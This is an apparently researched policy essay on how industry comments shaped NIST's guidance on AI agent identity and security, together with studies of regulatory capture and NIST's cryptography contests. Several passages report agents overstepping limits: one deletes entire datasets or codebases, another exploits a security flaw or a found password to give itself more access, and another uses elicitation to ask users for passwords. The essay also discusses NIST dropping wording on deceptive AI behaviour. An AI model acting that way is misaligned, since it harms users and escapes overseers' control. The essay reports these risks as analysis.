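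Others had reached the same view independently of the concept paper. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), its March submission builds on a white paper from October 2025, four months before NIST's paper came out. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), published on 20 March and not submitted to NIST, calls for each agent to have a unique, short-lived identity. Several organisations therefore wanted the same thing, and NIST's staff already largely agreed with them. Incidents in 2026 probably explain little, because the security failures that Fisher and Galluzzo mention are older and involved attackers who obtained long-lived tokens that had nothing to do with agents.

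The August post also names specifications that the February paper did not. They include Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes a stolen token useless without the matching key, and Rich Authorization Requests, which let an agent ask for permission to pay one particular bill instead of for access to all payments. But both extend OAuth, and Booth and colleagues had listed OAuth "and extensions". NIST is more likely to have picked up AuthZEN from outside, a standard way for software to ask a separate system whether an action is allowed, because it was not on the February list in any form.

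AuthZEN belongs to the OpenID Foundation, so the foundation had a reason to suggest it. But Fisher and Galluzzo attribute it to the "Open Identity Foundation". The foundation is unlikely to have got its own name wrong, so Fisher and Galluzzo probably did not copy the sentence from anything it sent. Galluzzo runs NIST's digital identity programme and would have known about AuthZEN anyway.

The change in NIST's emphasis is clearer on human approval. In February, Booth and colleagues asked how to connect an agent's identity with a person's to support "human-in-the-loop" authorisation. By August, NIST was warning that too many requests for approval bring "a severe risk of consent fatigue", in which users click "allow" without reading. Anthropic had made a related point to CAISI in March, arguing that if people have to approve every action, they "might as well do the task directly".

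The two arguments differ, though. Anthropic was mainly worried about losing the benefit of having an agent. Fisher and Galluzzo reason from an older attack on people's logins, in which an attacker who already has the victim's password sends repeated login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim gives in and approves one. Identity specialists have known about this attack for years, so they didn't need to learn of it from an AI company. Some of the 600 responses could still well have persuaded NIST to give the problem its own section.

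The August post did cite one vendor-made text, but it was MCP's documentation rather than a submission. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask its user for more information. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that an agent could use it to ask for a password, and they cite MCP's warning against using it for sensitive information as an example of emerging good practice. A company whose protocol is widely used can therefore shape guidance through its documentation, without writing to NIST.

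SpruceID's request for a test has not visibly affected NIST's guidance so far. SpruceID wanted the planned demonstration to compare OAuth with verifiable credentials on security, scalability and the work of running each system. Verifiable credentials are signed digital statements that an agent could carry and show to any organisation that trusts the signer. The comparison would have been useful, since Booth and colleagues listed OAuth as a standard to implement and did not propose testing it against an alternative. NIST already knows about verifiable credentials, because Fisher also co-leads its project on mobile driver's licences, a related technology. The August post was about existing bad habits, so there was little reason to discuss the test there. NIST could still include it in the demonstration.

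Fisher and Galluzzo had promised a second post about the principles that agent identity systems need. That post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October, with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy as Booth's co-authors. Three of the four had written the February paper, so largely the same people chose the candidate standards, asked the public to comment on them and then wrote the principles. This is a sensible way to run a small project, but it makes it hard to separate what they learned from the comments from what they already thought. According to Identiverse, Galluzzo was also scheduled to speak at a conference on 10 November about how the feedback "has shaped" the planned project. He is well placed to know, but he also has a reason to describe a consultation he helped run as influential.

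NIST could settle much of this by publishing the responses and answering them, as it already does in cryptography. A summary of the feedback can show which concerns were common, but readers can't credit a change to a particular company without seeing who proposed what and whether NIST gave that proposal as its reason.

### Harm without an attacker

In March, Anthropic complained that NIST's definition of an incident, which uses a test of "lawful authority", does not cover harm done by a "well-functioning, non-compromised agent" acting within its permissions.

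In their joint October document, NIST, the NSA and CISA defined a term for incidents caused by an agent's uninstructed actions and placed it beside the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which they left unchanged. This is close to what Anthropic had requested, which was "shared vocabulary" rather than a precise test.

Two of Anthropic's three examples fit, because the agent that sends a message through a calendar invitation and the one that works out colleagues' salaries both do something nobody told them to do. The third, an agent that deletes too many emails, is harder to place, because whether its action was "uninstructed" depends on whether the instruction means what the user wrote or what the user wanted.

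The general idea was already in the January request for information, so it cannot have come from Anthropic. Anthropic added a specific argument about the legal definition and identified the passages that caused the trouble. NIST could also have taken that argument from Microsoft, which made a similar complaint. If NIST did act on the docket, Anthropic probably deserves only part of the credit.

Other parts of NIST had similar concerns. In August, Fisher and Galluzzo described agents with broad access that accidentally delete "entire datasets or codebases". They also warned that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a security flaw, or use a forgotten password it finds, to give itself more access. Neither case involves an attacker. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on comments about the concept paper and on conversations with people in the field, so the concern was reaching NIST through more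 than one channel.

Real incidents could also have pushed NIST to act. In March, Anthropic was still describing attacks from its own research, which it called "the usual order for a technology at this stage". NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May, and by October it was writing with two agencies that deal with attacks on real systems. These events are equally consistent with practical experience overtaking the argument about definitions and with Anthropic's argument giving the workshop something to discuss.

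Most likely, NIST was already worried about agents that cause harm on their own, and the submissions from Anthropic and Microsoft helped it see that its definition of an incident did not cover such agents. Dated drafts could test this. If a draft from before 9 March contains the new definition, Anthropic's submission did not prompt it. If the definition first appears in a draft from later in March, with a note citing the docket, the submissions almost certainly mattered. A first appearance straight after the May workshop would be harder to interpret, because people from companies that had filed comments may well have attended.

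### The risk that NIST took out

NIST had named this kind of harm once before, in the April 2024 draft of its profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, and removed it from the final version that July. One of the risks in the profile, "Human-AI Configuration", concerns what can go wrong when people and AI systems work together. Anthropic compared the two versions of this entry in a footnote to its March submission. The draft included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". In the final version, the entry covers only:

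- treating an AI system as if it were a person;
- distrusting a machine's advice because it comes from a machine ("algorithmic aversion");
- trusting that advice too readily ("automation bias");
- relying on the system too much;
- becoming emotionally entangled with it.

All five describe how people react to an AI system, whereas the words NIST cut describe what the system itself does. An editor might have cut them simply because they were in the wrong place, since misalignment is an odd thing to list next to emotional attachment. But then NIST would presumably have moved them to another entry, and Anthropic says NIST dropped the language entirely.

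Anthropic had a reason to mention the cut, since it was trying to persuade NIST that the agency's documents had a gap. But both versions are public, so anyone can compare them. Anthropic's footnote gives no reason for the change.

NIST's staff must have given the risk some credence at first, because they put it in the draft and, according to Anthropic, cited research on deceptive behaviour to support it. Something changed between April and July. Companies may have asked NIST to remove the words, perhaps because they thought the risk too speculative for a guide that ordinary businesses would use. NIST's own reviewers or another part of government may have thought the same. A lack of new incidents might also have made the research seem weak. None of these explanations is clearly better than the others.

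Deletions are harder to trace than additions because they leave no new wording in the final text to compare with the comments. The best evidence would be a comment on the April draft that quotes the deleted phrase and asks NIST to cut it, and a reply from NIST agreeing. A request for a shorter document or a narrower list of risks would be weaker evidence, since NIST could have met it by cutting something else. Unlike in cryptography, NIST did not have to give a reason for the change.

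In 2026, Anthropic was partly asking NIST to restore a deleted idea that NIST's own staff had written down two years earlier. Someone who read only the March submission and the October definition could easily conclude that Anthropic had introduced the idea to NIST.

### What was still open to comment

At least one important text was still open for comment in December 2026. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of SP 2400-102, which classifies attacks on machine learning systems and the defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. This edition concentrates on attacks against agents and adds an index of them. It groups attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they happen.

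The draft has the same title as AI 100-2, the 2025 classification that Anthropic had criticised for leaving out failures that involve no attacker. NIST's description of the new edition is still entirely about attacks. The October definition may therefore go for a while without a matching list of the ways an agent can cause harm without being attacked. A company that wants such a list could ask for one before the deadline, although NIST could reasonably reply that it belongs in a different document.

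NIST says the draft is based on a literature review, conversations with experts and research by its own staff. In its announcement, NIST does not mention the March docket or name the experts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company whose researchers took part in those conversations had more influence than one that filed twenty pages of comments.

The influence of comments on this draft should be easier to trace than that of the March submissions, if NIST publishes the comments. CAISI requested information before there was any text to change, but this draft is public, so a reader can compare its wording with a comment and then with the final version. The stakes are also fairly high for a document that only defines terms, because NIST intends it to "inform other standards and future practice guides". If a vendor persuades NIST to call something an attack, or to describe a defence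 in a way that fits the vendor's product, later authors may repeat the wording without knowing where it came from.

The agent identity project was also still taking comments by email. Its draft project description will be the first place to check whether the NCCoE took up the requests from SpruceID and 1Password, because it has to set out what the NCCoE intends to build. Vendors have also been making their case in comments under the August post. Atsign, for example, explains how its own design gives every agent a separate key and asks to get involved. Several other commenters argue that checking an agent's identity at the start is not enough, because the agent may switch tools or hand work to another agent partway through, and its original permission then no longer fits what it is doing. Unlike the emails, these comments are public, so anyone can compare them with what NIST writes next.

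## How often do public comments change the final text, and whose comments?

When US agencies cite public comments in their final rules, the text usually stays the same, and researchers disagree about whether businesses are more successful than other commenters at changing it. Most of this research covers binding federal rules, not voluntary standards. It is still useful for judging NIST's agent guidance because it draws on thousands of comments, while comparing NIST's texts with a few submissions yields only a handful of cases.

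### What would count as evidence of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count industry influence as capture only if it works against the public interest repeatedly and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
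- show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They accept that this test will miss some real cases, but think false alarms are far more common. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". The letter records only one interested observer's prediction, though scholars have often cited it as evidence of capture.

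Agreement between a rule and an industry's wishes does not prove capture either, as Carpenter explains in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book. Several generations of researchers have found such agreement, but few could rule out other explanations. An agency may have good reasons to give some firms more weight, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. Verifiable identities for agents could be a case of shared interest, since both Okta and think tanks with nothing to sell asked for them.

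Neither of the two most interesting changes in NIST's texts meets the test for capture. Anthropic asked for something like the October 2026 definition of harm from an agent's uninstructed actions, but it is hard to see how the definition hurts the public. The removal of "misalignment" from NIST's 2024 profile arguably did hurt the public, but there is no evidence that a company asked for it. The case for capture would be stronger if a NIST guideline recommended GoDaddy's naming service after GoDaddy had pressed for it, despite good evidence that another design was safer.

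Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped or completely replaced. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by what Congress wrote into law. That works less well for technical guidance, because a statute is unlikely to specify how an AI agent should prove whom it works for.

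*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a company can dominate a regulatory decision without persuading anyone, even if it never planned to. US law requires an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule but puts almost no limit on how long or technical the comments can be, which gives everyone an incentive to send too much. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can keep sending letters, memos and data until the agency's staff fall behind. Smaller groups don't have the resources to read it all and gradually drop out, which leaves fewer people to point out what is wrong or irrelevant.

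Carpenter and Moss would not call an unintended result capture, even if the rule were just as one-sided. Wagner's version is also narrower than the usual worry about vendors and standards, because an agency can depend on a vendor's facts even if the vendor sends only three pages, as long as nobody else has those facts.

### How often agencies change the text

Agencies revise their proposals heavily whether or not anyone influences them. Andrew Leahey, writing on the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment* blog, reports that only a third of proposed obligations (single binding requirements, such as a deadline or a duty to report) remain in the final rule. With so many changes, many commenters will find a revision close to something they asked for.

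Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examines 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 to see whether the binding text changed where an agency cited a comment. For about two-thirds of the citations it did not, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues report in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). The text did change for the other third, though the agencies might have made some of those changes anyway. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

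The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* counts issues instead of citations and covers only rules with large economic effects. Agencies made a change on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. Comments on a rule's legal foundation got much more detailed replies than others but rarely changed the policy, which fits Love's explanation.

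*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that give feedback on proposed rules, used a language model to compare each of 1,000 comments with a provision of the proposed rule and its final version. In 13.8% of cases, the final text used specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency met the commenter's concern in its own words. It rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and in the rest the comment and the provision only shared a topic. The sample included only provisions that the agency had changed or added, so the success rate for all comments is probably lower.

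Wording from comments carried over more often into new provisions (26.0%) than into amended ones (10.8%). This could matter for a request for information, because an agency without a draft has only new text to write. A vendor that supplies a good definition at that stage may have better odds than one that tries to change a definition later.

More attention from commenters does not clearly lead to more change. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and extracted 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 of those rulemakings. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. But rules that attract many comments may change more throughout. Within a single rulemaking, the link between attention and revision was too weak to distinguish from chance. Whether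 commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference.

Fan and Yao matched comments to only 684 of the obligations, so at least 85% of the revisions must have changed obligations that no commenter in their data had addressed. This result probably understates the influence of comments. More than half of the EPA comments in their wider collection consisted only of an attachment, and they recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments for the rulemakings they studied. Many organisations submit their comments as PDFs, so the study may have missed much of the most detailed lobbying.

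### Whether businesses do better

Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. Tran and colleagues cite two, one by Marissa Martino Golden in 1998 and one by David Nixon and colleagues in 2002 that examined comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

Yackee and Yackee found the opposite in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, but other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as business's share of the comments rose. If the same holds at NIST, vendors should have an advantage in the agent docket, because most respondents are companies or trade associations.

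This is better evidence of business influence than of capture. Businesses may succeed because they know more about what will work, or because they ask for smaller changes. Requests for clarification succeed more often, and companies that must comply with a rule have good reason to make them. Love also finds that well-resourced groups get many citations for comments that the agency rejects, so counting citations as successes overstates their influence.

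Fan and Yao found weak evidence that organisations mostly win small changes. Organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA only reworded, but on 57% of those it changed in substance. Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it, and when they used a stricter method, organisations were the majority of commenters on almost no obligations. Their "organisations" also include charities and local groups, so we can learn little from this result about companies in particular.

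Maraam Dwidar's research, described in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, suggests that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organisations. A naming system that GoDaddy proposes alone might therefore be less likely to be adopted than one that universities and rival companies also back.

### What evidence commenters supply about AI

The study by Tran and colleagues is the closest match to the NIST docket, because it covers comments on AI policy and includes requests for information as well as proposed rules. They found 40 dockets at 10 federal agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. They analysed 2,664 of these, after removing near-identical letters from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

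The researchers wanted to know who gives officials evidence and what kind they give. They used a language model to extract each comment's citations, and tested it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They then estimated how many sources different groups would cite in comments of the same length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table gives the other groups' totals relative to that figure, and how much of the research each group cited was its own.

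| Commenter | Citations at equal length (business = 1) | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 40.3% |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 13.7% |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 15.6% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.6% |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 15.6% |
| Individuals | 0.62 | not given |

The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did (7.84 times in the study's text, 8.16 in its figure). Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case.

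Self-citation depended more on the organisation than on the sector, although Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves most, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. In this part of the study, 38 organisations, 5% of the commenters, made 54.8% of all self-citations. They included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Universities referred to their own research most often in Tran and colleagues' data, although their discussion says businesses did. Businesses stood out for citing their own preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

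Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They see civil society groups as "honest brokers", who bring in a range of evidence and leave options open, and businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for a particular policy. They think any such risk comes from the few organisations that keep introducing their own evidence.

The findings on citations don't rule out information capture. Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters supplied, but didn't examine how commenters used each source or what officials did with the evidence. Wagner worries about sheer volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of that from the analysis. Businesses were the largest group in the sample, with 709 comments, so an official may still spend more hours reading business comments even if they have fewer sources per page.

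Citations are also a poor measure of what vendors know. Anthropic's data on how often experienced users let its coding agent act without approval would count no more than a link to a news article, and might not be counted at all. Yet officials want this kind of material. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A university's longer list of papers might be easier to check but less useful for deciding whether an agent should ask for approval at every step.

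### Why voluntary standards may differ

An agency that makes a binding rule must consider public comments and respond to the significant ones, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program explains in *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). Courts long considered whether an agency had done this when deciding whether its rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, according to Levin (2025), the Supreme Court first described the requirement as a separate procedural duty. Under either approach, a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

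NIST owes no such answer to the companies that responded to its request about agents. Courts also have little reason to review a guideline that nobody is legally bound to follow. A review in Jotwell's *Breaking News* notes that critics have long complained that agencies use guidance to avoid public comment and sometimes judicial scrutiny. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) similarly argues that rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies turn to guidance, which makes them less accountable. NIST's situation is a little different, since Congress did not ask it to regulate agents and the agency has invited comments on most of its work.

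The lack of a legal duty to respond to comments could reduce their influence, because NIST can ignore a good one without explaining why. But it could also make some comments more influential. A regulator that copied a company's wording into a binding rule would have to answer rivals who objected during the comment period, while NIST can adopt the same wording in a guideline without saying where it came from. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, and Love's method would not help much, because it relies on agencies citing the comments they received.

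Information capture of the kind Wagner describes is probably less of a problem at NIST. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests tended to file massive comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit. Vendors have little reason to do this if there will be no lawsuit. NIST can also concentrate on what it finds useful. But it still depends on vendors for facts about deployed agents, however short their comments are.

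### Influence that leaves no comment

Counting comments misses influence outside the docket. Holm and Goodwin cite research that found organised groups had extensive influence both before and during the formal comment period. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, a company may already have got what it wanted, and its comment may just ask the agency to keep the text. A study that looks for changes between the proposal and the final rule would then record no influence.

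Companies can also lobby the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' regulations. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) covers more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rule. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, since businesses may choose to lobby on rules that are already likely to change.

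A count would also leave out NIST's listening sessions, workshops and NCCoE demonstrations. A company that works on an NCCoE project for months could have a large effect on the resulting guide without filing a comment. A thirty-page comment might have no effect if the company that files it takes part in none of these activities.

People also move between companies and agencies. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) noted that research on lobbying had not yet accounted for insider expertise in agency policymaking. This expertise would be especially hard to trace in technical work, where an agency may hire someone because they have built the kind of system it is writing about. An engineer who leaves an identity company for NIST might draft a sentence they would once have submitted as a comment, and anyone comparing the docket with the final text would attribute that sentence to NIST.

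## When has open competition between submissions made a security standard better?

The best evidence that vendors can improve a security standard comes from two contests in which NIST asked for complete designs and invited everyone to try to break them. One produced AES, the cipher that replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The other produced standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Companies entered both contests, and a design lost once somebody found a serious flaw in it, even if a well-known entrant had submitted it.

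DES had no such contest. IBM designed it in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and NIST's predecessor received no other suitable entry. Critics objected from the start that its 56-bit key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

### How NIST chose AES

NIST made its formal call for a new cipher in September 1997. Every entry had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and the winner had to be public and royalty-free worldwide. NIST had worked out the judging criteria from public comments and an open workshop. Security came first, ahead of cost and flexibility. NIST received 21 submissions and admitted 15 of them in August 1998 (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, *Status Report on the First Round*, 1999).

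Within eight months, researchers had reported major attacks on five of the 15 candidates. In three of those cases, the attackers included designers of competing ciphers. Three designers of Twofish attacked FROG. Lars Knudsen, who co-designed Serpent, and Vincent Rijmen, who co-designed Rijndael, attacked LOKI97. A group that included designers of Serpent and Twofish attacked MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry. These rivals had an obvious motive, but NIST did not have to trust them, because anyone with the training can check an attack on a published cipher. NIST itself verified the attacks on MAGENTA and LOKI97.

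NIST was strict about repairs to submitted ciphers. It refused a corrected version of CRYPTON because the changes would have invalidated most of the analysis others had done, and it counted the need for a security fix against a cipher. But it let IBM change its cipher, MARS, to use less memory, since most of the analysis still applied.

MARS became one of five finalists in August 1999. The others were RC6, from RSA Laboratories; Twofish, from a team based largely at the security company Counterpane; Serpent, from three academics; and Rijndael. Rijmen, at the Catholic University of Leuven, designed Rijndael with Joan Daemen, at the company Proton World International. NIST received 136 sets of comments on the finalists and posted them all. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) write in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that nobody reported an attack on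 the full version of any finalist. In October 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, which was fast on almost every kind of computer and needed little memory.

The algorithm chosen as AES has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a new attack on AES, but it worked only on a version with some of the rounds of scrambling removed and affected no system in use.

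The contest deserves only part of the credit for this. The main fault of DES was its short key, which NIST corrected in the call for submissions, before anyone had submitted a cipher. The rivals helped remove weak ciphers quickly and gave the survivors a kind of scrutiny that NIST's staff could not have supplied alone.

Vendors also helped settle whether there should be one winner or several. Some commenters wanted a second cipher in case the first was broken. Vendors replied that customers would then demand both, which would increase costs and exposure to patent claims. Most people at the final conference wanted a single cipher, and NIST chose one with no official backup, reasoning that products would keep supporting other ciphers anyway.

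### Judging ciphers without an agreed score

NIST decided against giving each cipher a numerical score because people disagreed about how to weight the criteria, and any score could have been disputed. Even security, the most important criterion, had no accepted measure. One proposal was to estimate the fewest rounds a cipher needed to be secure, then calculate how far its actual number of rounds exceeded that minimum. A cipher that needs 10 rounds and has 12 has a margin of 20%.

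Eli Biham, another of Serpent's designers, proposed a version of this measure that normally added two rounds to the minimum as a precaution. The Twofish team was sceptical of the addition. NIST also tried a simpler version based only on the largest number of rounds that anyone had attacked. The table gives both versions for the five finalists, using figures from the first-round report by Nechvatal and colleagues.

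| Cipher | Margin by Biham's measure | Margin by rounds actually attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Serpent | 88% | 113% |
| MARS | 60% | 166% |
| Rijndael | 25% | 66% |
| Twofish | 14% | 166% |
| RC6 | –5% | 25% |

Serpent ranks first by its own designer's measure, and Twofish ties for first by the other. Designers naturally measure what they took most care over, so this could happen without either team being dishonest. But if NIST had let one contestant choose the measure, that choice would have strongly influenced which cipher won. Nechvatal and colleagues add that such measures are biased against ciphers that attract more scrutiny, because more people have tried to break them. Rijndael won the competition despite ranking third or fourth on both measures.

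### Post-quantum cryptography

NIST ran the second contest on a much larger scale. Its December 2016 call drew 82 submissions, and it accepted 69 as complete. It cut these to 26 in 2019 and to 15 in 2020. Most teams included people from both universities and companies. The team behind Kyber, for instance, included researchers from IBM, the chipmaker NXP and several European universities.

NIST announced its first four choices in 2022: Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+. The first three are based on the mathematics of lattices (Zong, 2025, *The Mathematical Foundation of Post-Quantum Cryptography*). In August 2024, NIST published three of the four as standards. Kyber, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, was renamed ML-KEM, and Dilithium, which produces digital signatures, was renamed ML-DSA.

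Researchers broke two other candidates in 2022. Rainbow was one of the last three signature schemes under consideration when Ward Beullens of IBM Research found a way to recover a secret key, at the lowest security level, in about a weekend on a laptop. IBM researchers had helped design the other two finalists. SIKE, whose team included Microsoft and Amazon staff, had just advanced to a fourth round when two Leuven mathematicians, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

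NIST's post-quantum contest worked in that neither Rainbow nor SIKE became a standard. But researchers broke the two schemes more than four years after they were submitted, and several rounds of expert review had missed the flaws. The AES contest took about three years from the call for submissions to the choice of a winner. On that schedule, NIST would have chosen among the post-quantum designs before anyone knew these two were unsafe.

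Patents nearly changed the outcome as well. In 2022, NIST announced that it was still negotiating with patent holders over Kyber and might choose NTRU, another finalist, if the talks failed. It reached agreement later that year. The threat was credible because NTRU had survived the same attacks, so NIST had an alternative if the patent holders refused its terms.

### What AI has done to the survivors

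NIST had meanwhile opened another contest for signature schemes, and in 2026 one candidate was withdrawn after researchers used an AI system to find an attack on it. The candidate, a lattice scheme called HAWK, had passed two rounds of review. Researchers at Anthropic used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find a shortcut that halves HAWK's effective key strength, CyberScoop reported. For HAWK-256, a small version, the estimated work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the model took about 60 hours to develop and check the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, but they had known about the attack since June, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, so they had weeks to check the mathematics.

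On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that bear on the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and certain problems about it are very hard to solve without a secret key. Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks essentially ignore this pattern. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits it.

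In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, assessed the claim. When the number of structured blocks stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each block. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth. But the advantage appears only as n becomes very large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, which also makes the new attack much slower. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The panel concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards", though it expects the attack to improve soon.

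NIST took the same view on 3 December, saying that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It also told organisations to move to those standards faster. It gave no technical reasons, so an outsider learns much more from the panel.

Cryptographers can read the lattice result in two ways. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, finds it reassuring that AI companies are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and have found nothing better than this result. Anthropic was more cautious, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). It still rates both standards among the strongest available, but the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The panel asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort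 they had spent on each. Those reports would help decide between the two readings, because a failed attack is good evidence of security only if people know how much effort went into it.

Critics had raised the issue of structure before. In June, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that supporters of ML-KEM were describing only part of what an attacker could exploit. Bernstein had a stake in the argument because he had co-designed NTRU Prime, a competing lattice scheme that NIST did not choose. But losing contestants are also among the few people with both the knowledge and the motive to keep examining the winner after others have moved on.

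The panel now wants NIST to standardise more designs based on different mathematics, "even at some cost in efficiency". This is close to the argument for a backup that NIST turned down in 2000. NIST had already moved some way in this direction by selecting SPHINCS+ and, in 2025, HQC, neither of which depends on lattices.

### A framework without rival designs

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had heavy industry input but no competition between submissions. President Obama ordered it in February 2013, after Congress failed to pass a law on the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. NIST published a request for information that month and held five workshops around the country. It released a preliminary framework in October and the final version in February 2014.

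The 2014 framework was a list of outcomes under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. (NIST added a sixth, govern, in 2024.) Next to each outcome, it listed standards that many companies already followed, such as ISO 27001. Commenters could call the framework incomplete, burdensome or unclear, but they couldn't break it the way Beullens broke Rainbow.

The most visible change industry brought about was to the privacy appendix. In the October draft, the appendix set out what an organisation should do about personal data in each of the framework's categories. Companies objected that it went beyond common practice and would discourage firms from using the framework. Harriet Pearson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, submitted a shorter alternative on behalf of several industries. NIST announced in January 2014 that it would adopt that approach, and the final text replaced the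 appendix with a brief, general section. NIST also moved its list of areas that needed more work from the framework to a separate roadmap.

This is an unusually clear case of a submission changing a NIST text, because the draft, the alternative and NIST's explanation were all public. The shorter section may well have persuaded more companies to use the framework, but it gave them less to do about privacy, so whether it made the framework better depends on which of these mattered more. NIST published a separate Privacy Framework in 2020, which suggests the subject needed fuller treatment.

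The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations were using the framework by 2015, and a 2017 executive order made it compulsory for federal agencies. It is much harder to say whether the framework prevented attacks. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the agencies responsible for critical industries had not measured improvements across their sectors. Wide use is decent evidence that industry comments made the framework practical, but it does not show that they made anyone more secure.

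NIST's work on AI has mostly followed this pattern. In September 2025, for example, NIST presented a project to adapt SP 800-53, its existing catalogue of controls, to AI systems. The January 2026 request about agents asked for practices and evidence rather than complete, competing designs.

### Could a contest work for agents?

The cipher contests had rival designs, published criteria, patent commitments and reviewers who benefited from finding faults. The Cybersecurity Framework had many reviewers, but they had no design to try to break, and no drafts competed on equal terms. Agent security could meet some of these conditions, though not for every part of an agent.

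Rival designs already exist for agent identity. An agent could prove its authority with an extension of OAuth, verifiable credentials or a domain name. These do somewhat different jobs, whereas every AES candidate used a key to turn one 128-bit block into another. NIST would therefore have to choose a narrow task first. One option is the credential that an agent passes to a second agent when it delegates work. The call for submissions could require every design to show who gave the original order, prevent the second agent from gaining extra permissions, and let the user cancel the delegation within a minute. SpruceID took a small step towards this when it asked the NCCoE to compare OAuth with verifiable credentials, though NCCoE projects normally test whether vendors' products work together, not which approach is best.

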